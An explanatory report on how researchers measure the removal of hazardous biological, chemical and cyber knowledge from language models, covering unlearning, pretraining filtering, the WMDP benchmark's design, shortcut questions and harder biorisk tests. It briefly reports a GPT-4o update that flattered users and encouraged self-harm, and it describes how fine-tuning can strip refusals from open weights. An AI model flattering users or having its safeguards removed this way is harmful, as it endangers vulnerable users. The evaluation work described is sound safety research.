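# Measuring the Removal of Hazardous Knowledge from Language Models: Unlearning, Benchmark Targets and Contaminated Training Data

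## What it means to remove hazardous knowledge from a model

Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model means ensuring that it lacks information that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, without damaging its other abilities. Some developers alter a model they have already trained, a method called unlearning. Others remove the dangerous material from the training text before training begins, which is called pretraining filtering.

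Researchers mostly judge removal with one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge that is close to truly dangerous knowledge but not itself that dangerous. When a developer reports that a model's WMDP score has fallen sharply, readers need to know what the test measures, whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, and whether the training data contained material that compromised the test.

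### How a model acquires facts

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called its weight. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage, in which developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training on a chosen dataset, such as radiology reports or examples of helpful answers.

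Models learn facts through repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the number of times a fact appears in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining and tracked the probability the model gave them. The probability rose through many tiny updates and decayed unless the fact appeared again. In the experiments in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted made-up facts into the training text of small models with 360 million weights each. Accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Real text is messier, since a page can mention a town without stating the fact in question, and studies of natural corpora report slower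 learning.

When a model knows a fact well, it has usually learned it from many passages with different wordings, so deleting one of them from the corpus changes little. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast models with databases because nobody can cleanly find and delete one item among a model's weights.

### Open weights

Some developers sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only several months.

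A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can remove its copy, but copies on private machines will still work.

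Once people have the weights, the developer also has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or pass on the model, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. The new owner can easily switch off safeguards outside the weights, such as software that screens questions and answers. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights themselves and hold up when the owner fine-tunes them.

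### Refusing, unlearning and filtering

If bread were dangerous, a developer might want a model that could not help anyone bake it but could still help with other cooking.

The approach that takes the least work is to train the model to refuse. The developer fine-tunes the finished model on examples in which it declines bread requests, so it politely declines when a user asks for a sourdough recipe. The weights still hold the flour ratios, proving times and oven temperatures, because the extra training has only taught the model when to decline. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues call refusal training the primary safeguard against misuse and note that adversarial prompts can get past it. If the weights are open, anyone who has them can also fine-tune the refusals away.

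Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer gathers a forget corpus, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain corpus, which represents the knowledge to keep. Here the forget corpus would contain bread books, bakers' manuals and articles on sourdough, and the retain corpus would contain text on soups, roasts and salads, along with ordinary prose. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget corpus and as well as before on the retain corpus. A user who asks for the sourdough recipe gets a vague or wrong answer instead of a refusal.

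A lower test score does not show whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge or only stopped expressing it, since either would lower the score. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting to mean that the system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge in the forget corpus. A model that stops exhibiting knowledge its weights still retain has only suppressed it, and a user may still recover it by some other route. If the weights no longer retain the knowledge, no rewording of the question will bring it out. Li and colleagues present unlearning as removal, and argue that an unlearned model is safer because someone who gets past its refusals still cannot obtain the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues reply that most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression methods, with more in common with ordinary behavioural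 training than with any unlearning of information.

Pretraining filtering avoids the dispute by acting before the model is trained. The developer searches the corpus for documents about bread, discards them, and pretrains the model on the rest. The weights cannot hold knowledge that no remaining document taught. However, the developer must decide what to remove before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and must find the relevant documents. A filtered model that has learned to cook can still follow and explain a bread recipe that a user pastes into the prompt.

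### Deleting records and deleting a field

Researchers first developed unlearning in response to privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers commonly interpret this right as covering models trained on those data, though lawyers still dispute that. A privacy request targets a set of records, such as a person's address and letters, that the company can identify. The limits of that set can be unclear, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs extends to family pictures or to those in which the person stands in the background. Barez and colleagues still consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable records.

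Removing hazardous knowledge from a model is difficult for the same reasons that removing its knowledge of bread would be. Nobody has a list of the documents that make a model competent at baking bread, or can say exactly where the subject ends. Pizza dough is nearly bread, and the biology of yeast matters to bakers, brewers and doctors. If a developer removes too little, the model can still work out how to make a loaf from what it knows of flour, yeast and ovens, but removing too much leaves it unable to cook. Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, yet removing all school chemistry would be far too broad.

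Removing a domain of hazardous knowledge is a different technical problem from the one earlier methods addressed. Li and colleagues observe in the WMDP paper that most of those methods erased specific samples or facts, not whole domains. A forget corpus for a domain is only a sample of it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may derive from records nobody can identify, so a convenient forget corpus can leave out documents that contributed to that capability.

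*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) specifies only what the model should keep, instead of what it should forget. It has the model generate varied text and trains it towards giving every possible next word equal probability on that text, while fine-tuning it as usual on the material to retain. No one then has to list the dangers, but the boundary problem remains, because the model may lose any useful knowledge that nobody thought to list. The method may therefore suit a hospital's medical assistant better than a general-purpose model.

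### The retrained control

If the aim is to leave a model as though it had never learned about bread, the obvious comparison is with a second model trained from the start without material about bread. Researchers call this second model the retrained control.

The idea has an exact form. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget and R the rest. Let A be the training procedure, so that the original model is A(D) and the control is A(R). An unlearning method U takes the original model and F, usually with some help from R, and produces a new set of weights. Xu and colleagues give the condition for exact unlearning:

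U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(R).

The condition concerns distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same documents in a different order produce different weights and somewhat different answers. For the same reason, agreement between the unlearned model and one control on a finite list of questions, such as a thousand about bread, is evidence for the condition but does not establish it.

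The control is the natural standard because it shows how a model performs without the knowledge. A model with no bread documents in its corpus will still get some bread questions right, by guessing or by reasoning from general cookery, so zero is the wrong target score. The control also provides a baseline for speed of learning. If an unlearned model learns baking from a few pages much faster than the control does, it probably retained some of the old knowledge.

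Developers can rarely afford to train a control model from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Every new definition of the data to be forgotten also needs another run. One way researchers get around this is to teach the model the knowledge first. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because the model learned these facts in fine-tuning, the control needs only another round of fine-tuning without the authors to be unlearned. Hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining and is spread over an unknown number of documents, so success with invented authors may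 not carry over to it.

The other way is to pretrain models small enough that the training can be repeated. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch with identical settings, some on the full corpus and some on a filtered one. Any difference between the two groups is therefore the effect of the data. But these models are far smaller than the ones that cause most concern.

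Even a perfect control has the boundary problem, because someone must still choose F. It may also produce content that its developers meant to exclude. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had taken and shared their own photographs of him. Similarly, a control trained without any bread manuals could still learn a good deal about bread from restaurant reviews.

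### Reading the scores

Without a control, researchers fall back on the score that pure guessing would earn. On a four-choice test this chance level is 25%, so the informative part of the scale runs from 25% to 100%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, and therefore k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing 20%. Xu and colleagues cite an unlearning method, ReGLU, that lowered a model's average score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival method. By this formula, those scores correspond to knowing about 13% and 17% of the answers. The formula is crude, because ruling out two options raises a model's expected score above chance even when it doesn't know the answer, but it helps prevent misreading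 35% as knowledge of about a third of the answers.

Scores from random guessing also vary. The biology part of WMDP has roughly 1,200 questions, and a model that guessed on all of them would score between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 95% of runs, so differences within that range mean little. A score well below the range is suspicious, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than chance would explain must have some way of identifying it.

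Another weakness of the 25% mark is that a ruined model also reaches it. Scrambling a model's weights drops its WMDP score to chance, but it also destroys the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore report a test of retained ability alongside WMDP, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. MMLU covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and its questions also have four choices, so its chance level is also 25%. Developers hope to see WMDP fall to near 25% while MMLU stays the same. In the ReGLU comparison, every model kept at least 95% of its original MMLU score, so general damage does not explain the fall on WMDP.

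An unchanged MMLU average is weaker evidence that a model has kept nearby knowledge. On a test with fifty equally weighted subjects, a model that falls from 70% to 25% in one subject loses less than a point overall. An unlearning method could therefore remove harmless virology along with the dangerous kind and barely change the average. Xu and colleagues warn that a fixed set of retained tasks can miss such losses, and recommend also asking about closely related facts. For the bread model, that would mean testing pizza and brewing as well as soup.

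## Proxy knowledge: what the WMDP questions test

A public list of questions about building weapons would help people who want to build them. The WMDP questions therefore test proxy knowledge, which is closely related to hazardous knowledge but safe enough to publish. Researchers hope that a model without the proxy knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge, so the value of a low score depends on how strongly the two are related.

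### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues collected questions about three kinds of knowledge related to hazardous knowledge: precursors, neighbours and components. Precursors are things a person would learn on the way to the hazardous knowledge. For example, research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent comes before the development of new viruses. Neighbours belong to the same topic as the hazardous knowledge but are less sensitive. Some chemistry topics contain questions of very different hazard levels, so Li and colleagues took questions from near the boundary. Components are parts of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs, among other things, a payload (the code that does the damage) and a way of infecting its target, so a model that understands neither will struggle to help build one. Many components also have harmless uses, so they chose ones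 that are mainly offensive.

If a model must not help anyone bake bread, growing a sourdough starter would be a precursor, making pizza dough a neighbour and kneading a component. A developer could publish questions about all three without publishing a bread recipe.

The WMDP paper also sorts knowledge into green, yellow and red hazard levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Yellow is specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology or the reverse engineering of software. Red covers actual weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper proposes removing yellow knowledge in order to remove red knowledge, while keeping as much green knowledge as possible. Every WMDP question tests yellow knowledge, so the public benchmark can't directly check whether red knowledge is gone.

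### How the authors wrote the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, or about $55 a question. They started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and the points where a language model might help. The biology threat model runs from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. The cybersecurity one runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in, and the chemistry one from obtaining materials to using the finished weapon. The writers then produced questions an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

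The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, so cybersecurity makes up more than half of an average over all questions. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions concern a single stage of an attack, finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. The benchmark concentrates on this stage because it is often the hardest, and because much less skilled people can use the code once someone has packaged it. An earlier version of the dataset had 4,157 questions, so scores from the first weeks after release may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

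Li and colleagues also dropped any question that a domain expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts examined every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers then helped check the dataset against United States export controls. This filtering protects the public, but it also removes the questions closest to the hazard. Li and colleagues say that the biology questions about constructing an agent mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. A model that can answer those questions would therefore mainly save an attacker the effort of searching.

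Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Their concern is understandable, since the largest category, with 127 of the 408 questions, covers general knowledge about materials, and chemists need to understand properties such as solubility and density for almost any purpose.

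Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, so their models kept nearly all their chemistry knowledge. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions before and after unlearning. The larger Yi-34B fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%. A developer who reports unlearning "on WMDP" may therefore mean only two of its three subjects. Li and colleagues consider biology the best target of the three because it includes topics that are mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, which a model can lose without much harm to defensive work. Most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders.

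### From a low score to little help for an attacker

Li and colleagues write that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack" the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A model that scores near chance lacks the knowledge in the questions.
2. A model that lacks this proxy knowledge also lacks the hazardous knowledge connected to it.
3. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge cannot give an attacker much help.

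A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may only have suppressed it. Refusal can't produce a low score under the WMDP scoring method, which takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that would otherwise refuse still gives an answer. But the test would miss knowledge that stays in the weights without affecting those four probabilities.

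The link between proxy and hazardous knowledge is strongest for components. A model that doesn't understand an essential part of a weapon will have trouble explaining the whole, unless it has memorised the instructions. For neighbours, the link is only a correlation. Models learn related topics from the same textbooks and papers, so a model that never learned one of them probably never learned the others. That inference is reasonable for a model whose training text contained little on the subject. It is weaker for an unlearned model, because unlearning uses texts chosen to resemble the questions. This might make the model fail on the tested topics but leave its hazardous knowledge of related ones intact.

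A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still be useful to an attacker, depending on who the attacker is and what they can already get. Someone who has found a technical paper can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Li and colleagues limit their claim to models that users reach through a developer's servers, because anyone with the weights can train the knowledge back in. An attacker might also want help that has little to do with recalling facts, such as planning a project or writing software.

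Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. A model can also score well by memorising key facts without understanding the concepts, and many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues suggest treating a score above some threshold as a reason for closer examination, for example by having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

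Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, and came to a similar view. They regard low scores on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but consider high scores very ambiguous.

### The questions too sensitive to publish

"The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" tests the link between proxy and hazardous knowledge directly, using 122 especially hazardous biology questions withheld from the public release. The paper uses RMU, the unlearning method released alongside WMDP, to unlearn biology in Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the public biology questions, and it also fell on the private ones. The paper concludes from this that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.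 It plots the private accuracies but does not give the exact figures.

This is the most direct evidence for the proxy argument, and it is fairly limited. If the private questions also have four options, a model that guessed on all 122 would score between about 17% and 33% in 95% of runs. The test would clearly show a collapse from a high score, but it could miss a small remnant of knowledge. By the formula for converting scores into knowledge, a model that still knew a tenth of the answers would score about 32.5% on average, within the guessing range. The test also covered only one small model, one unlearning method and one subject, so there is no equivalent evidence for cybersecurity.

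Another possible explanation for the result is that RMU damaged the model's knowledge of the whole field, since it also removed much of its harmless introductory virology. Such broad damage will lower scores on every question in the field, public or private, whether or not the facts tested depend on one another. That still makes the model less useful to an attacker, but a more precise method that removed only the facts in the public questions might leave more of the private knowledge intact.

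### Ordinary specialist knowledge

Many WMDP questions are about things that scientists and security staff need to know. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, argues that a significant portion of the benchmark is benign specialist knowledge. Its example is a question about the advantage of one method of comparing DNA sequences over another when screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies screen these orders to prevent misuse, so the question is as relevant to defenders as to attackers. The paper adds that people may legitimately want such information for education or defence, and that the questions would not generally count as harmful requests.

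The researchers responded by building a variant called WMDP-evil. They had a language model rewrite each question so that the person asking had a malicious purpose but the correct answer stayed the same, then kept only the rewritten questions that an automated moderation tool flagged as harmful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model similar in size to Zephyr-7B, scored about 15% on WMDP-evil, below the 25% expected from guessing, most likely because refusals counted as wrong answers. After further training that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, it scored between 63% and 65%.

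The rewritten questions require the same facts as the originals, so the low starting score reflects the model's unwillingness to answer far more than any lack of knowledge. WMDP-evil is therefore a better test of whether a model will help someone with bad intentions. The original WMDP is more suitable for judging removal because it better tests whether the model has the knowledge.

The objection does not refute the proxy argument, since the yellow category consists of specialist knowledge by design. It matters more for the side effects of unlearning. If a large share of the questions test ordinary expertise, a model that scores at chance has lost knowledge that honest users need, and a fall in the score reflects both that loss and the safety gain. *Token Buncher* does not count how many questions are benign, so the size of the problem is unclear.

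### What factual questions leave out

Ho and Berg think that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz, and suggest this may be because the benchmark was designed to support unlearning research, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Making something in a laboratory also requires tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Some of it is physical skill, which comes only with practice and which no multiple-choice test can measure. A weapons project would also need well-equipped facilities, which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Sceptics of the danger from language models argue that these physical obstacles matter more than missing facts.

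Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical obstacles and that knowledge can sometimes help people get around them. Ho and Berg think the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill. Expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge, such as how to find out why an experiment failed, can be tested in writing. They also note that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities.

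WMDP also does not test planning or tool use. A model can recall every fact in a subject and still be unable to carry out a long task, and a model with gaps in its knowledge can fill some of them with a search engine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may miss hazards that appear only in larger end-to-end tests, and that the questions cannot show whether a model would give useful help at the right moment. They warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety" after unlearning.

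### What developers test now

Developers have largely moved on to harder tests for assessing the biological and chemical risk of new models. The most prominent is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions, which often include images, cover problems that arise in virology laboratories, and were written with the aim that nobody could look up the answers online. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

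Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the test works in its latest version. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. There is no partial credit. If a question has n statements and a model picks a non-empty set of them at random, its chance of being right is

1/(2ⁿ − 1).

That is about 7% with four statements and 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP. Guessing therefore contributes much less to the score.

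Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. It compared Beam with twelve other open models on four tests of biological knowledge, none of them WMDP. One of the tests, World-Class Biology, covers advanced research problems and requires written answers. In the other three, the model must find all the correct statements.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
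|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The expert figures are only rough comparisons. On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, for example, each expert answered a selection of questions matched to their field, while the models answered all of them. Even so, all 13 models beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test. The strongest closed models also beat experts. SecureBio found that one unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the full VCT, including the questions with images, and outperformed every expert who had taken it.

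These harder tests still rely on proxy knowledge, but the proxy is closer to the work an attacker would have to do. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so an evaluator must infer weapons-related ability from performance on practical virology.

Some evaluators also test whether a model can carry out tasks. Reflection AI gave the model Beam a DNA design exercise in which it could write and run programs, and it succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. The exercise used only ten DNA sequences and automated checks, and nobody tried to make the designs in a laboratory. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the general aim as moving beyond testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands people's ability to do harm.

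Human uplift studies address that question most directly. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare their performance on the same task. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports such trials alongside long-form virology tasks, knowledge questions and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the models. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

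Uplift studies are closer to the real concern than a quiz, but they are harder for outsiders to interpret. Ho and Berg note that in the Claude Opus 4 trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, while the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that. That puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Most existing trials are also done on paper. Laboratory trials could still mislead, because the task might be too simple, the organisers might supply equipment that a real attacker would lack, or the study might end long before a determined attacker would give up.

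Developers also draw different conclusions from similar evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, which brings extra safeguards. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" even though Beam beat the expert reference on all four knowledge tests. Under its framework, Reflection looks at how much risk a release adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models, and several of those scored as well or better. A high score, even on the harder tests, therefore doesn't settle how dangerous a model is.

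WMDP still appears in developers' reports. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that it was one of the three most common publicly described benchmarks in developers' biological risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists WMDP's biology and chemistry questions among the tests one developer used, along with the VCT. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model's biology capabilities significantly exceeded those of human experts. xAI's 2026 card for Grok 4.6 still includes a WMDP section, though WMDP is now one of seven biological and chemical tests.

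WMDP scores are less useful to developers than they once were. In the WMDP paper, GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. The biology score corresponds to knowing about 76% of the answers and guessing the rest. By June 2025, Ho and Berg described the benchmark as largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored so close to the maximum that it could hardly distinguish between them.

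Saturation matters much less for unlearning, because researchers measure how far a score falls, and a high starting score leaves more room to fall. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, still uses the same 3,668 questions. It also notes that WMDP, unlike TOFU, has the practical advantage of needing no preliminary fine-tuning. But a drop in a model's WMDP score after unlearning does not show how the model would do on the VCT or in an uplift study. To find out, researchers would have to run those tests on the same model before and after unlearning.

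## What a multiple-choice score shows

The formula that converts a score into a share of known answers is right only if a model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer. Models usually guess better than that, because the wording of the options often reveals the answer. A model that knows no biology can therefore score well above 25% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. A score can also understate what a model knows, because unlearning can push it down to chance by damaging how the model answers, even if the weights still hold the knowledge.

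### Answering without the question

Suppose a test asks why bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking it, and the options are "for flavour", "to add salt", "to cool it" and "to control where the crust splits as the loaf expands in the oven". Someone who had never seen bread could pick the last option, because people who write questions tend to phrase the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones. This is a shortcut question, meaning one that a model can answer from the options alone.

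EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. By the formula, a model that knew nothing but followed this rule would seem to know 28% of the answers. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, put the rule's score at 42%, perhaps because they measured length differently. They also found that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are correct most of the time. The small model they studied, gemma-2b-it, chose "All of the above" even when they moved it to the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

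The researchers then tested Gemma-2b-it on all 24 possible orders of the four answer options. It got 560 of the 1,273 questions (44%) right in the ordinary order, but only 172 right in all 24. For 39 of those 172, it still chose the right answer in every order when the researchers deleted the question. That leaves 133 questions, about 10% of the test, compared with the 25% that the formula gives for a score of 44%. The 10% is probably too low an estimate of what the model knew, because one wrong answer in 24 rules out a question even if the model knew the fact.

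To find the shortcut questions, EleutherAI showed three large open-weight models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, 32% of the test. If the models' correct answers had been independent of one another, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so some questions must be easy to guess from their options.

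A model could also choose the right answer without seeing the question if the test was in its training data. Leaked questions cannot explain how well Llama 3.3 guessed, though it was the best guesser of the three, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. A question joined the shortcut set only if Llama 3.3 also got it right, so leaks into the other two models' training data could not have put it there on their own.

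Models can also score well on other benchmarks without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can reach 70% this way on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense. EleutherAI used HellaSwag to check that its filtered models had kept their general abilities. On MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, a model scored 51% when given neither the image nor the question, against a chance level of 10%.

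There are also signs of guessing on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after unlearning and a later attempt to restore the knowledge. The right answer was the longest option on 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of the rise in accuracy may reflect a recovered ability to guess rather than recovered knowledge.

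### Scores with and without the shortcut questions

Removing the 405 shortcut questions left 868, which EleutherAI calls the robust subset. It scored its unfiltered model and one of its filtered models (from the "weak" version of its filter) on both groups.

The unfiltered model correctly answered 297 of the 405 questions in one group (73.33%) and 375 of the 868 in the other (43.20%), for a total of 672 out of 1,273 (52.79%). The filtered model correctly answered 230 (56.79%) and 294 (33.87%), for a total of 524 (41.16%).

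| | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weakly filtered model | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Fall in percentage points | 11.63 | 16.54 | 9.33 |
| Fall as a share of the score above 25% | 42% | 34% | 51% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the robust questions and about two fifths on the whole test. Both shares have margins of error of at least ten percentage points either way, so they could easily be the same. The score fell by fewer points on the robust questions (9.33) than on the whole test, but the unfiltered model had scored only 18.2 points above chance on those questions, compared with 27.8 on the whole test.

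Correcting for chance in this way is common practice. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about the audiovisual arts, uses a version that also works when questions have different numbers of options. A question with K options earns

(a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K),

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Random guessing averages zero, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. When every question has four options, the average is the same as the share k in the earlier formula. The correction removes only the benefit of blind guessing, so a model that always picks the longest option still gets credit for it.

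The shortcut questions do measure some knowledge, since filtering lowered the score on them by 16.54 points. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a superficial trick. Or it might notice that the other three don't break down naturally, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that the second route uses real ability, so a model's success without seeing the question does not prove that the item is faulty. Llama 3.3 could have reached some of its 405 answers because it knew the biology, and removing those questions would discard valid evidence.

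The robust subset probably still contains questions that some models can guess from the options alone. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly that way, and the subset excludes 405 of them. The other 291 are among its 868 questions, so Llama 3.3 would score about 33.5% on the subset without seeing the questions. The filtered model scored 33.87% when it was given the questions. The comparison is loose because Llama 3.3 is ten times larger and presumably knows more biology, but guessing could account for most of the nine points by which the filtered model still exceeds chance.

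*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that models could guess the answers to some law questions from the options alone. Removing the questions that one model could guess did not stop the next model from guessing others, and rewriting the wrong options didn't help either. A different format did work. In 1,655 items from Swiss university law exams, every option refers to statements listed in the question, such as "i and iii", so the options reveal nothing when the question is missing. WMDP's options are mostly self-contained statements, which a model can judge one by one.

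The filtered model might also have scored lower because filtering removed practice questions along with the biology, leaving it less used to the multiple-choice format. EleutherAI tested this by training both models on another 98,764 multiple-choice items, after removing any that mentioned the filtered topics. The unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% on the robust questions and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. (The unfiltered model's starting score differs slightly between EleutherAI's tests.) The gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it.

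### Scoring the answer without the options

Cloze scoring removes the options from the prompt altogether. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare it with the usual letter scoring, which takes the most probable of the letters A to D. In cloze scoring, the model receives only the question. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds the full text of each candidate answer in turn, and takes

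the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) × log P(a | question),

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by the length matters because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers look improbable however natural they are. Three tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a joint probability of 0.008. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of only about 0.001, although the model finds each of them much less surprising.

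Under cloze scoring a model does not see the list of options, so it cannot compare their lengths, spot the odd one out or rule out implausible ones. EleutherAI had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "All of the above" as an option, leaving a cloze subset of 1,076. It then ran its unfiltered model and six other open-weight models of similar size on all versions of the test.

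| Model | All questions | Shortcut | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 87.65% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
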